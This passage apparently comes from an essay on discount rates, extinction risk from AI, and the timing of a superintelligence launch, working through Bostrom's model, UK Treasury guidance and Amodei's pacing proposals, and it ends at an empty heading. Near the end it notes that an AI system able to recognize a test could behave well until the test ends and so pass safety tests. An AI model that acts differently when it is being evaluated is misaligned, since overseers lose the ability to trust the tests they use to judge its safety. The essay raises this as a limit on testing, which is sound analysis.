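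Neither Stern's rate of 0.1% a year nor Nordhaus's 1.5% fits a total extinction risk of 1% a century, which implies an average hazard of about 0.01% a year. Stern's rate is consistent with a 1% allowance for AI only if other causes account for nine tenths of the hazard, which someone very worried about nuclear war might believe. If the hazard were Nordhaus's 1.5%, AI would account for one part in 150 of it, and the other causes would be more urgent.

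People sometimes defend a rate of 1% or 2% by saying that humanity might not be around to enjoy the benefits, but few of them would accept the probability of extinction that this implies. The test doesn't refute a δ justified on other grounds, such as impatience or special duties to the living, and it doesn't refute Nordhaus's δ, which he didn't justify by extinction.

### The British allowance for catastrophe

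HM Treasury's guidance *Discounting* (February 2026) includes 1% for "catastrophic risk", which it labels L, in the official British discount rate of 3.5%. Another 0.5% is for pure time preference, and the rest comes from growth.

If L were the yearly chance of extinction, an L of 1% would imply a 63% chance that humanity dies out within a century. The Treasury can't have meant that. Its guidance gives natural disasters unconnected with the project as an example of what L covers, and includes in L a small premium because projects tend to pay off most when incomes are high. It also warns that catastrophic risk can differ a lot between countries, which would be odd if it meant the risk of human extinction.

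In their independent report for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) found that L mixed existential risk, individual deaths and the risk of projects becoming obsolete, each in unspecified amounts. They recommended keeping the 1% but justifying it instead as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the rest of the economy.

They treated disasters separately and with the opposite sign. The possibility of a severe economic collapse lowers their risk-free discount rate by half a percentage point, because people who may be poorer later have more reason to save. A UK government policy paper had drawn the opposite conclusion about L, saying that if it is high, society should consume relatively more in the near term, before the shocks arrive. The conclusions differ because extinction, unlike a depression, would leave no one to use the savings.

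In November 2026 the government cut the headline rate to 3%, as Freeman and Groom had recommended. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Freeman and Groom break the 3% into a 2% risk-free rate and the 1% premium, neither of which has a separate component for human extinction.

Freeman and Groom say that *real options* methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open, handle extinction better than ordinary discounting does. For projects large enough to change the economy's growth rate, they want officials to analyze welfare directly instead of using a standard discount rate. Both recommendations suit AI much better than revising L would.

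### How the argument goes round in a circle

When extinction risk from AI goes into the discount rate, it can seem to justify itself:

1. AI will cause extinction with some yearly hazard.
2. Welfare in a given year counts only if someone is alive to enjoy it, so this hazard belongs in the discount rate.
3. A higher discount rate lowers the continuation value, V, which is what an extinction would destroy.
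4. When V is lower, a given risk of extinction costs less, so society should accept more hazard from AI.
5. The hazard society accepts is the hazard that step 1 assumed.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 are reasonable, but step 1 treats the hazard as a fact about the world, while step 5 treats it as something society chooses. A smoker could argue in the same way that there is little point in quitting, because smokers die young and he probably won't live to see the years he would gain. He has predicted an early death by assuming that he won't quit, and then used that prediction to decide whether to quit.

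The reasoning is legitimate when the hazard is someone else's choice. If another country will run a 10% risk whatever Britain does, British planners should take that into account, because it slightly reduces what Britain's own risks could destroy. A company can say the same about its competitors. But if every company reasons this way, together they create the hazard that each took for granted.

### Keeping background hazard and AI hazard apart

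The solution is to sort hazards by whether the schedule for AI affects them. Background hazard, such as the chance of an asteroid strike, stays in the discount rate as M. AI hazard enters only through the survival probability, S(t), which now means the chance that no *AI* catastrophe has happened by year t. Society should then maximize

∫ e^(−(δ+M)t) S(t)[u + b(h(t))] dt

This is the earlier formula for expected welfare, with M added to the discount rate. The planner chooses the hazard h for each year, and those choices determine S. The same calculation therefore gives both the AI risk and how much that risk reduces the weight on the future, so the planner doesn't have to guess one to find the other.

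With a ceiling, the circle becomes almost harmless. However society uses an allowance of B, S can never fall below e^(−B). AI risk can therefore reduce the weight of any future year by at most

1 − e^(−B)

If the allowance for AI extinction risk is 1%, that risk can justify a total discount of just under 1% at most, whether for the year 2100 or the year 9000. A discount *rate* of 1% a year, by contrast, takes off 63% after one century and over 99% after five. Someone who accepts a 1% ceiling and cites AI extinction as a reason to discount the future can therefore mark it down by 1% only once. Discounting at Nordhaus's δ takes off that much every eight months.

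The same limit applies to V. If the planner faces no scarcity charge and returns diminish slowly (θ = ½), the best hazard is proportional to 1/V². A 1% fall in V would raise it from, say, 0.1% a year to 0.102%. So the circle exists under a ceiling, but it is too weak to justify much extra risk.

The bound is less comforting for large allowances. The AI Futures Project's monthly cap could permit a summed hazard of 54%, at which the bound would be 42%.

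The bound also depends on later governments keeping to the ceiling. If they renew a 1% allowance every twenty years, AI hazard has the same effect as permanently adding 0.05 percentage points to the annual discount rate. A planner who expects this has a reason to value the distant future less and so to take more risk now, which can bring back part of the circularity.

Some apparent background hazard may also depend on AI. Suppose δ is 0.1%, background hazard is 0.1%, and advanced AI would permanently halve the background hazard, say by stopping pandemics. The value of the future would rise from 500 years of present welfare to 667. A planner could justify up to a 25% risk of extinction for that gain, if there were no safer way to get it. In such a case, M can't be a fixed part of the discount rate, because it changes with the schedule for AI.

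### Why a capped hazard leaves an endless future endless

Stern's 0.1% also keeps expected total welfare finite. If welfare continues at one unit a year forever, the undiscounted total is infinite. With a constant extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, the expected total is 1,000 units.

A capped AI hazard can't make V finite. Even if society uses its full 1% allowance, there is a 99% chance that no AI catastrophe ever happens, and 99% of an infinite value is still infinite. For V to be finite, a planner needs a background hazard that doesn't fade away, a positive δ, or a final date.

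A planner with none of these can still compare two schedules that use the same allowance, because the chance of survival is the same under both once they have used it up. But comparing either schedule with using no allowance gives an absurdly strong result. The 1% risk reduces the expected value of an endless future by 1%, so no temporary benefit could justify it, not even curing every disease a thousand years sooner.

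Few people would accept this, so there is reason to include at least a small background hazard, which is realistic anyway. If the hazard is 0.01% a year, the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare, and a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of 100 of those years.

### What double counting costs without a ceiling

Suppose there is no ceiling and society picks one hazard rate, h, to keep forever. Present welfare is 1 a year and AI adds 10√h, so a hazard of 1% a year would double welfare. Total expected welfare is then

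(1 + 10√h)/(δ + h)

The numerator is what people get each year, and the denominator is the combined rate at which the planner discounts later years. The denominator already includes AI hazard as h, so a planner who also adds it to δ counts it twice.

Setting the derivative to zero gives √h + 5h = 5δ. With δ at 1%, the best hazard is 0.17% a year. Now suppose an official adds an extra 1% to δ "for extinction", meaning extinction by AI. These calculations show the effect, with the last column measured at the correct δ:

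| True δ | Rate the planner uses | Hazard chosen | Chance of catastrophe in a century | Total expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.17% | 16% | 121 years |
| 1% | 2% | 0.54% | 41% | 113 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.2% | 1,024 years |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.20% | 18% | 480 years |

With a true δ of 1%, double counting triples the hazard but reduces total welfare by only 7%, because much of what a catastrophe would destroy is so far in the future that it counts for little. With a true δ of 0.1%, the same mistake multiplies the hazard by about 85 and reduces total welfare by more than half. The planners who care most about later generations therefore have the most to lose from double counting extinction.

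If the extra 1% is a real *background* hazard, adding it is correct, and 0.54% is the right answer for a planner with a δ of 1%. So an official who doesn't know whether a vague label like "catastrophic risk" includes AI can't tell whether to accept a hazard of 0.17% or 0.54%.

A planner can also find the right hazard by starting with a wrong guess and correcting it. Suppose the planner with a δ of 1% assumes that later generations will accept a hazard of 1% a year. The future is then worth 100 years of present welfare, so V is 100. With no ceiling, the best hazard for this year is 0.25%, where the marginal benefit equals V. But later generations face the same choice, so the planner should assume that they will choose 0.25% too. That raises V to 120 and lowers the best hazard to 0.174%. Another round gives 0.172%, and further rounds barely change it. The circularity does no harm if the planner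 updates the assumption each time, but stopping after the first round would leave the hazard too high, at 0.25%.

In this model, assuming too low a hazard for later generations also leads today's planner to accept too much risk. If the planner assumes that later generations will accept no hazard, V is again 100, because they forgo AI's benefits, and the planner again chooses 0.25%. The right hazard for later generations is the one that maximizes V, so any other assumption makes the future seem less worth protecting.

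A ceiling would stop double counting from increasing the total risk, but double counting would still change when the risk is taken. In the logarithmic benefits-only model, if double counting raises δ from 0.1% to 1.1%, the share of the allowance used in the first twenty years rises from 2% to 20%.

### Does more danger weaken the case for safety?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that recognizing a danger of extinction makes people less willing to prevent it. In their model, humanity dies out each year with probability M. If it survives, each person dies that year with probability m, whatever their age. People have no other reason for impatience. Growiec and Prettner then work out how heavily different people would discount the future.

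A selfish person discounts at roughly M + m, because it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. Someone who cares about their family line, or "dynasty", discounts at M + m − b, where b is the birth rate. If births match deaths, only M remains, because children can replace people who die in ordinary ways but not those who die in an extinction. A planner who adds up the welfare of all humanity reaches the same rate as the dynasty in the long run.

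Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene". A parent's death removes all of that person's genes, while a birth passes on only about half of them, so births only partly make up for deaths. Here are the rates for a population of constant size, with m at 1.25%, which gives a life expectancy of about 80 years, and with births making up for half of the genetic loss from deaths. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates from the paper:

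| Whose welfare counts | Discount rate if M is 0.1% | If M is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | 1.35% | 2.25% |
| A genetic lineage | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| A dynasty, or all of humanity in the long run | 0.1% | 1% |

A higher M raises both discount rates by the same amount, but the proportional increase is much larger for people who care about their descendants. Their rate rises tenfold, while the selfish person's rises by two thirds. In the model, discount rates depend on what people *believe* about M, so a convincing warning about AI could make them more impatient even if the real danger hadn't changed.

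Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger gives people less incentive to invest in avoiding it, which makes extinction more likely. They offer this as one reason governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes. But they allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure will work, because people can then approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time.

This exception covers most of the cases that matter, because people who pay for AI safety research generally hope it will reduce the risk of extinction. The paradox applies more clearly to investments that don't affect that risk, such as a railway that will take sixty years to pay for itself.

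The philosopher David Thorstad makes a stronger version of the argument in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*. In his simplest model, each century is equally valuable and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. Removing all of this century's risk is then worth exactly one century of welfare, whether r is 1% or 20%. A higher r means that there is more risk to remove, but also that humanity is likely to die out sooner afterwards, and the two effects cancel.

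A high r lowers the value of a measure that removes a fixed amount of risk. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a century of welfare if r is 1%, but only five years if r is 20%.

Both arguments can be tested with one formula. If welfare is constant and the hazard from all causes is M, then V = 1/(δ + M). With δ at 0.1%, the values in years of present welfare are:

| | M = 0.1% | M = 1% |
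|---|---|---|
| Value of the future, V | 500 | 91 |
| Gain from removing all of M for one year | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gain from removing 0.1 percentage points for one year | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Gain from removing 0.1 percentage points forever | 500 | 9 |
| Gain from halving M forever | 167 | 76 |
| Gain from removing all of M forever | 500 | 909 |

Greater danger makes the future less valuable, but it doesn't always weaken the case for safety. Removing the danger completely is worth almost twice as much when M is 1%. Small permanent improvements are worth far less, because a large danger remains afterwards. Growiec and Prettner's paradox and Thorstad's argument therefore apply to partial measures against a danger that will persist, but not to a measure that would end it.

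The results also suggest that removing one hazard makes removing another more valuable. Suppose the 1% consists of a 0.5% hazard from AI and a separate 0.5% hazard from pandemics. Removing either one alone gains 76 years, and then removing the other gains another 833. A government that evaluated each removal separately, assuming the other hazard would remain, would greatly underestimate the benefit of removing both.

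Thorstad recognizes that his result changes if the present is a "time of perils", in which risk is high but will fall very low if humanity survives. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each century after that, removing this century's risk is worth 200 centuries instead of one. He doubts that the risk will fall so far, since new technology keeps creating dangers.

Setting an allowance means assuming something like a time of perils for AI, because the hazard from AI can sum to only 1% over all years and so must eventually become tiny. But the allowance doesn't limit any other danger. If background hazard stays at 1% a year, V is still only about 91 years, and a 0.1% risk from AI means an expected loss of about a month of welfare, compared with six months if background hazard were 0.1% a year. Discounting for background hazard isn't circular, because AI policy didn't create it. But on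 this reasoning, someone who is pessimistic about nuclear war should be somewhat less worried about AI.

### Extinction risk inside interest rates

A planner might try to avoid all this by taking δ from financial markets, as Nordhaus did. But people who expect the world to end have less reason to save, so lenders want a higher return before they will give up spending now. If investors expect an extinction hazard of M, the real interest rate on a safe bond should be roughly

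δ + M + ηg

Suppose investors have a pure time preference of 0.5%, expect a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and have an η of 2 with growth at 2%. The interest rate will be 5.5%. An economist who subtracts 4% for growth will have 1.5% left and may call it all pure time preference. Nordhaus uses the same values, 5.5% for r and 1.5% for δ, though nothing suggests that his investors were thinking about extinction.

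If the investors' 1% was about AI and the economist then uses 1.5% in a model that counts AI hazard separately, the economist counts the hazard twice. In the example without a ceiling, the planner would accept 0.34% a year instead of 0.05%. The circularity also extends to investors, who may expect a catastrophe because they think the government is too lax. A government that takes its discount rate from them will then become more lax.

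The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates should be high whether investors expected it to go well or badly. People have little reason to save if they expect to be either much richer or dead. An interest rate alone can't show which outcome investors expect. With η at 2, a rise of two percentage points could mean that they expect growth to be one point faster, or that they expect a 2% yearly chance of extinction, which comes to 86% over a century.

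The distinction matters for the timing of AI risk because only a high background hazard would lower the value of what an AI catastrophe could destroy.

British bond yields show how hard it would be to separate the two. Freeman and Groom report a real yield of about 2.2% on thirty-year government bonds in June 2026, while their own estimate, based on time preference, growth and the risk of economic disaster, is 1.875%. The gap is about a third of a percentage point. If fear of extinction explained all of it, investors would expect roughly a 9% chance of extinction within thirty years. But Freeman and Groom say that such estimates never match market yields exactly, for many well-known reasons, so the gap is not evidence that investors expect this.

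An allowance of 1% spread evenly over a century would add only 0.01 percentage points to interest rates, a tenth of the smallest difference those published yields can show. So if investors trusted the ceiling, AI risk would barely distort a market-based δ. The distortion would be serious only if investors expected the government to exceed the ceiling by a wide margin, and no one could reliably tell from bond prices whether they did.

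Market rates may also reflect investors' fear of their own deaths. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish person's discount rate includes the individual mortality rate, m, but a planner for a population of constant size should leave it out. Freeman and Groom likewise recommend that the Treasury exclude individual mortality from its discount rate. With m at 1.25%, individual mortality could account for most of Nordhaus's 1.5%, even if nobody expected humanity to die out or cared less about people because they live later.

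## When to launch a risky system once: how discounting can hasten or delay

If conditions never changed, any risk worth taking would be worth taking immediately. But launching a powerful AI system may become less dangerous as researchers learn how to make it safer. A launch that is worthwhile today may therefore be even better in ten years, so we have to decide how long to wait.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) studies when to launch AI far more capable than people. He treats the launch as a single event that either kills everyone or succeeds. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* view would also count those of people who may exist later.

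### Bostrom's model

Without superintelligence, people alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average, so Bostrom sets their yearly chance of dying, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5%. He assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. That chance, m₁, is about 1/1400, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

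If the only options are launching now and never launching, launching now raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. That threshold depends on the assumption that people would live 1,400 years after a successful launch. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

Discounting also greatly lowers the highest acceptable risk, to 44% at a pure time preference of 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of present life, and the ordinary 40 years are worth 18.

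When waiting is possible, the decision also depends on s, the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of launching, and on the quality of a year of life, which is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. A successful launch is worth C = q₁/(m₁ + δ) to each person who lives to see it.

Suppose the launch risk is currently p, and consider waiting slightly longer. People get a little more ordinary life, worth q₀ a year, and the risk falls, which is worth spC a year. But some of them die before the launch and the rest get its benefits later, which together cost (m₀ + δ)(1 − p)C a year. It is time to launch when the gains no longer exceed the cost:

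q₀ + spC = (m₀ + δ)(1 − p)C

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = [m₀ + δ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + δ)] / (m₀ + δ + s)

If the risk is already below p*, people should launch at once. If it starts higher, at p₀, they should wait ln(p₀/p*)/s years.

Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year (s is about 0.105). With no discounting and no improvement in the quality of life, it is best to wait 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 18.6%. Launching immediately would give each person an expected 700 more years of life. Waiting raises this figure to about 910, even though a fifth of people die of ordinary causes before the launch.

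The wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. If progress is 1% a year, Bostrom's best choice in this example is to launch immediately, because people would die faster than the launch got safer. If it is 90% a year, the wait is only 1.7 years, because researchers would soon remove most of the danger.

### Why ordinary mortality works like a discount rate

Someone alive today has probability e^(−m₀t) of still being alive in t years. The benefits of a launch in year t are therefore worth e^(−m₀t) times as much to them as the same benefits now, before any time preference. Like a background hazard of extinction, m₀ adds to δ, so the formula uses m₀ + δ.

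Mortality alone, at 2.5% a year, acts as a higher discount rate than Nordhaus's δ of 1.5%. Bostrom's planner can value a year of life in 2060 exactly as much as one today and still want to launch soon, because more than half of the people this planner cares about would be dead if the launch came in thirty years.

The effect nearly disappears for someone who takes the impersonal view. The deaths before launch are still bad, but births replace the people who die, so a launch in thirty years would benefit about as many people as a launch now.

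The case for launching early would also weaken if medicine improved without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will soon drop by 90%. They might then do well to wait fifty years, since most of them would still be alive. The discount rate would matter much more in that world. Suppose mortality had already fallen to 1/1400, the initial risk was 50% and life after the launch would be ten times better. By the formula, the best wait would be 42 years at a δ of zero but only 8.5 years at 3%.

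### When discounting changes direction

One might expect an impatient planner always to launch sooner. Here are the best waits for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, with the risk at launch in brackets:

| δ | Life after launch no better, only longer | Life after launch ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years (19%) | 9.1 years (19%) |
| 1.5% | 10.4 (17%) | 6.0 (26%) |
| 3% | 11.3 (15%) | 4.1 (32%) |
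| 5% | 12.5 (13%) | 2.4 (39%) |

The waits of 9.4, 11.3 and 4.1 years come from Bostrom's tables, and the other figures are calculated from his formula. A higher discount rate lengthens the wait in the first column and shortens it in the second.

In the first column, delaying the launch by a year doesn't make that year any worse. The delay harms only the few people who die during it, and they mostly lose centuries of life in the distant future. Discounting reduces the value of those centuries, but a failed launch would still take away the next few years, which keep almost all their value. A higher discount rate therefore favors launching later.

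In the second column, everyone who waits a year has an ordinary year instead of one ten times better. Discounting hardly shrinks that loss, because it is immediate, but it does shrink the value of the long future that a failed launch would destroy. A more impatient planner therefore launches sooner.

Discounting changes direction at

q₁/q₀ = 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/s

which is 1.23 in this example. If a year of life after the launch is exactly 1.23 times as good as one before it, the best wait is 9.3 years at any discount rate. Above that, a higher rate hastens the launch, and below it, a higher rate delays it.

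A technology that is supposed to end disease and poverty should improve life by more than 23%, so on these assumptions discounting probably favors haste. The switch point is higher if safety progress is slow, at 3.4 for progress of 1% a year. At that rate, and with an initial risk of 80%, raising δ from zero to 3% lengthens the wait from 13 to 27 years if life becomes twice as good, but cuts it from almost 12 years to less than three months if life becomes ten times as good. Whether a higher discount rate supports an earlier launch therefore depends on what the launch would do for people besides keeping them alive.

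When safety improves quickly, the discount rate δ hardly changes the best time to launch. If an initial risk of 50% halves every year and life gets no better, the best wait is 3.9 years whether δ is zero or 3%.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom meant to include the impersonal case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but put it off to future work "which might never get done," according to his note above the web version. He had already argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that, from an impersonal point of view, even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it makes an existential catastrophe less likely.

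In another forerunner, published in 2021, Binder models the trade-off between the one-off risk of launching superintelligence and the background hazard humanity faces while it waits. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success equals the background hazard rate.

Bostrom's formula gives a similar rule once the mortality terms are removed. If the gain from a successful launch is very large, q₀/q₁ is close to zero, and

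p* = δ/(δ + s)

Any background hazard of extinction would again add to δ. In Binder's model, it takes the place of δ altogether.

The switch point was above 1 only because mortality fell at launch. Here it doesn't fall, so a higher δ always means an earlier launch, provided that the launch improves life at all. Even if AI also cut the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% a year, the switch point would only be about 1.009.

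Suppose the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. A planner with Stern's δ of 0.1% should wait 29 years, until the risk is down to 0.9%. With Nordhaus's δ of 1.5%, the wait is 4.5 years and the risk at launch is 12%. At 3%, Bostrom's middle rate, the planner should launch at once. These waits and the other impersonal figures below are calculated from the formula; Bostrom did not publish them.

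The gap is so wide because, when the gain is very large, almost nothing else matters to the decision. The planner compares how quickly discounting shrinks the gain with how quickly waiting improves the chance of getting it. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% is worth a delay of ten years at Stern's δ, but only eight months at Nordhaus's.

If life after the launch would be only twice as good, all three planners should wait longer, because ordinary life is then a larger part of what a failure would destroy. The waits become about 36, 11 and 6 years.

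Whether the planner counts future people affects the best wait more than the choice between Stern's and Nordhaus's rates of time preference (δ). If a planner with Stern's δ cares only about people alive today, the best wait drops from 29 years to about five weeks.

### Launching under an allowance

Now suppose society has a 1% allowance for catastrophic risk from AI and is willing to use all of it on this launch. The risk first has to fall from 20% to 1%, which takes 28.4 years if it falls by 10% a year. The planner with Stern's δ wants to wait 29 years anyway, so the allowance doesn't change that planner's choice. The other two have to wait 28.4 years, which reduces the disagreement among the three from up to 29 years to about seven months.

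Looser ceilings leave more to argue about:

| Ceiling on launch risk | Wait at δ = 0.1% | At 1.5% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 years | 4.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 29.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 29.0 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| 0.1% | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

A tight ceiling nearly removes the dispute about *when* to launch by giving the patient planner almost exactly what they wanted. By the other planners' own valuations, waiting 28.4 years lowers the expected value of the launch a lot, by 21% for the planner with Nordhaus's δ and by 47% for the one who discounts at 3%. Both would have good reason to oppose the ceiling when society was choosing it.

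Setting a ceiling on the launch risk is nearly the same as choosing a discount rate. A planner free to pick the launch date would launch once the risk fell to 1% if δ were 0.11%, to 5% if δ were 0.55%, and to 10% if δ were 1.2%. Regardless of the rate its treasury uses for roads, a government that sets a 1% limit for this launch is acting as if it had Stern's time preference.

This depends on how fast safety improves. With an initial risk of 20%, the best waits without a ceiling, and the time needed to reach 1%, are:

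| Yearly fall in risk | Stern's δ | Nordhaus's δ | Time to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 years | 0 | 298 years |
| 10% | 29 | 4.5 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

If safety improves by only 1% a year, the ceiling requires everyone to wait three centuries, far longer than even the patient planner would choose. If the risk halves every year, that planner would wait almost three years longer than the ceiling requires. The two waiting times nearly agree at 10% partly by coincidence.

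### The extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that AI companies should slow down. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time making AI systems reliably do what people want. He doesn't take the delay lightly, because he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

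Treat his proposal as a two-year delay of a launch whose benefits would be very large. Before counting anyone's mortality, the delay costs about 3% of the value of a successful launch at a δ of 1.5%, and 0.2% at 0.1%. For people alive today, mortality raises the cost. If the risk would otherwise be 20%, the delay is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below a certain level:

| Who counts | δ | Cost of a two-year delay | Risk must fall from 20% to below |
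|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including future people | 0.1% | 0.2% | 19.8% |
| Everyone, including future people | 1.5% | 3.0% | 17.6% |
| People alive today | 0.1% | 5.1% | 15.7% |
| People alive today | 1.5% | 7.7% | 13.3% |

Two years of safety progress at 10% a year would lower the risk to 16.2%. That is enough to justify the delay for both planners who count future people, but not quite enough for the two who don't. If the two years halved the risk, all four should accept the delay. Amodei gives no figure, but "greatly reduce" suggests a cut closer to half.

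The table's estimate of the loss is probably too high, because Amodei isn't proposing to stop. Companies would still release better models during those two years, and some of the medical benefits would come from systems well below the dangerous level.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, doubts that a year or two would be enough to make the risk very small, and thinks it would take many years and probably an agreement with China. A ten-year delay would reduce the launch's value by 1% at Stern's δ and by 14% at Nordhaus's. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the planner with Nordhaus's δ would be almost indifferent between waiting ten years and launching at once, though a delay of four or five years would be better than either.

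The concrete steps so far are much smaller. In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He said that Anthropic would try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and the 14-day version by about four weeks if companies kept to it throughout.

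At a δ of 1.5%, a five-month delay reduces the launch's value by about 0.6%, and a four-week delay by about 0.1%. Delays this short lose so little value that no discount rate in the debate gives much reason to refuse them. The serious objection is that they achieve too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if only six generations of models remain before humans lose control, a 14-day delay for each adds up to less than three months.

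### Leaving out people who don't exist yet

Häggström is also one of the harshest critics of Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he points out that Bostrom helped to found the tradition of caring about the distant future but leaves the distant future out of this paper. He accepts that Bostrom states this restriction openly, but says it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that his calculations favor. The thought of policymakers reading the paper gives Häggström nightmares.

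A commenter on the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that if earlier generations had taken a person-affecting view, they would have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The argument is a little unfair, since a person-affecting planner in 1500 should have noticed that alchemy didn't work. But it does show that this view lets people risk the whole future of humanity while counting only their own lives as the stake.

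Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but sees it as one part of a more complicated view, or one faction in a "moral parliament." He also argued that governments behave more as if they served existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Another commenter cited a survey in which people, asked in the simplest way, didn't rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

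That evidence shows that most people care less about future generations than longtermist philosophers do, but not that they care nothing, and even modest concern changes how long it is best to wait. For the planner with Stern's δ and an initial risk of 20%, the best wait is five weeks if only living people count and 29 years if everyone counts, as on the impersonal view. If the planner gives the two views equal weight, measuring each outcome as a share of what a perfectly safe launch today would be worth on that view, the best wait is about six years. With only a tenth of the weight on the impersonal view, it is still almost a year.

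### Whose operation is it?

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without better medicine. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

Häggström objects that surgeons need their patients' consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in return for living to a thousand, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, but Bostrom wrote in reply to a similar comment that one can analyze what a choice would do for people without settling who should make it.

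The analogy is weakest where patients differ. People with ten years left to live have an m₀ of 10%, and those with sixty have one of 1.7%. If life gets no better, nobody discounts, and an initial risk of 50% falls by 10% a year, the best wait is four months for the first group and almost 13 years for the second. Because everybody shares one operation, an early date that suits people with ten years left exposes those with sixty to a risk they would do better to postpone.

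Bostrom recognizes this conflict. He thinks that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would favor an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the opposite view, that people who reach about seventy have had a full life and gain little from living longer, which would favor the young and a much later launch. He argues that old age seems unappealing mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

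Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain the refusal that Häggström predicts. Bostrom includes a version of the model in which each additional year of life matters less than the one before, with the strength of the effect taken from health economics. When life after the launch is twice as good, δ is 3%, and a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, this lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. In the simple choice between launching now and never, with no discounting, the same risk aversion would lower the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. People who would refuse a 1% risk must care about something the model leaves out, such as their grandchildren or the survival of humanity, or perhaps they don't believe in the model's 1,400-year life expectancy.

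### Where safety progress comes from

The model's most fragile assumption is that the risk falls at a known rate just because time passes. Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, since the odds depend on how companies build it. By the same reasoning, s depends on how much safety work people do, and ten years without any would bring no safety progress.

The timing of a delay also matters. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to learn from, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. In a more elaborate model, Bostrom also assumes that safety improves fastest just after a system is ready to launch, when researchers can examine the real thing, and that progress slows once they have solved the easier problems. The best plan is then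 often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months to a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." But this result depends largely on the phases and rates he chose, which nobody has measured.

Testing can partly replace waiting. In another version, the planner doesn't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner should then use a rule that bases the launch decision on the test results, instead of setting a date in advance.

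A simpler example shows how much tests could matter under an allowance. Suppose a system's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, for an average of 20%. If it passes five independent tests of this kind, the average falls to about 4%, the same reduction as fifteen years of safety progress at 10% a year. But the tests may not be independent, because a system that can recognize a test and behave well until it is over could pass all five for the same reason.

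Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. It leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds, and assumes a single person could set the launch date. Real pauses may drive research underground or into the military, or turn into permanent bans. He says a pause might never end if people kept putting off the launch until tomorrow, as they might a swim in cold water. A planner with a constant δ wouldn't do this, because p* stays the same from year to year and the risk eventually falls to it.

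A pause could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving while AI development is paused, progress may be explosive when it resumes. Safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year cuts it by 19% over two years. If the sudden jump afterwards raised the remaining risk by a quarter, the launch would be slightly more dangerous than it would have been without the pause.

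## What models of AI growth and extinction find when the discount rate varies

Bostrom's planner takes a risk mainly so that people can live longer. Economists have more often asked how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth. Their answers range from almost none to almost any amount. A higher discount rate raises the acceptable risk in some models, lowers it in others and makes no difference in at least one.

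### A model in which the discount rate cancels out

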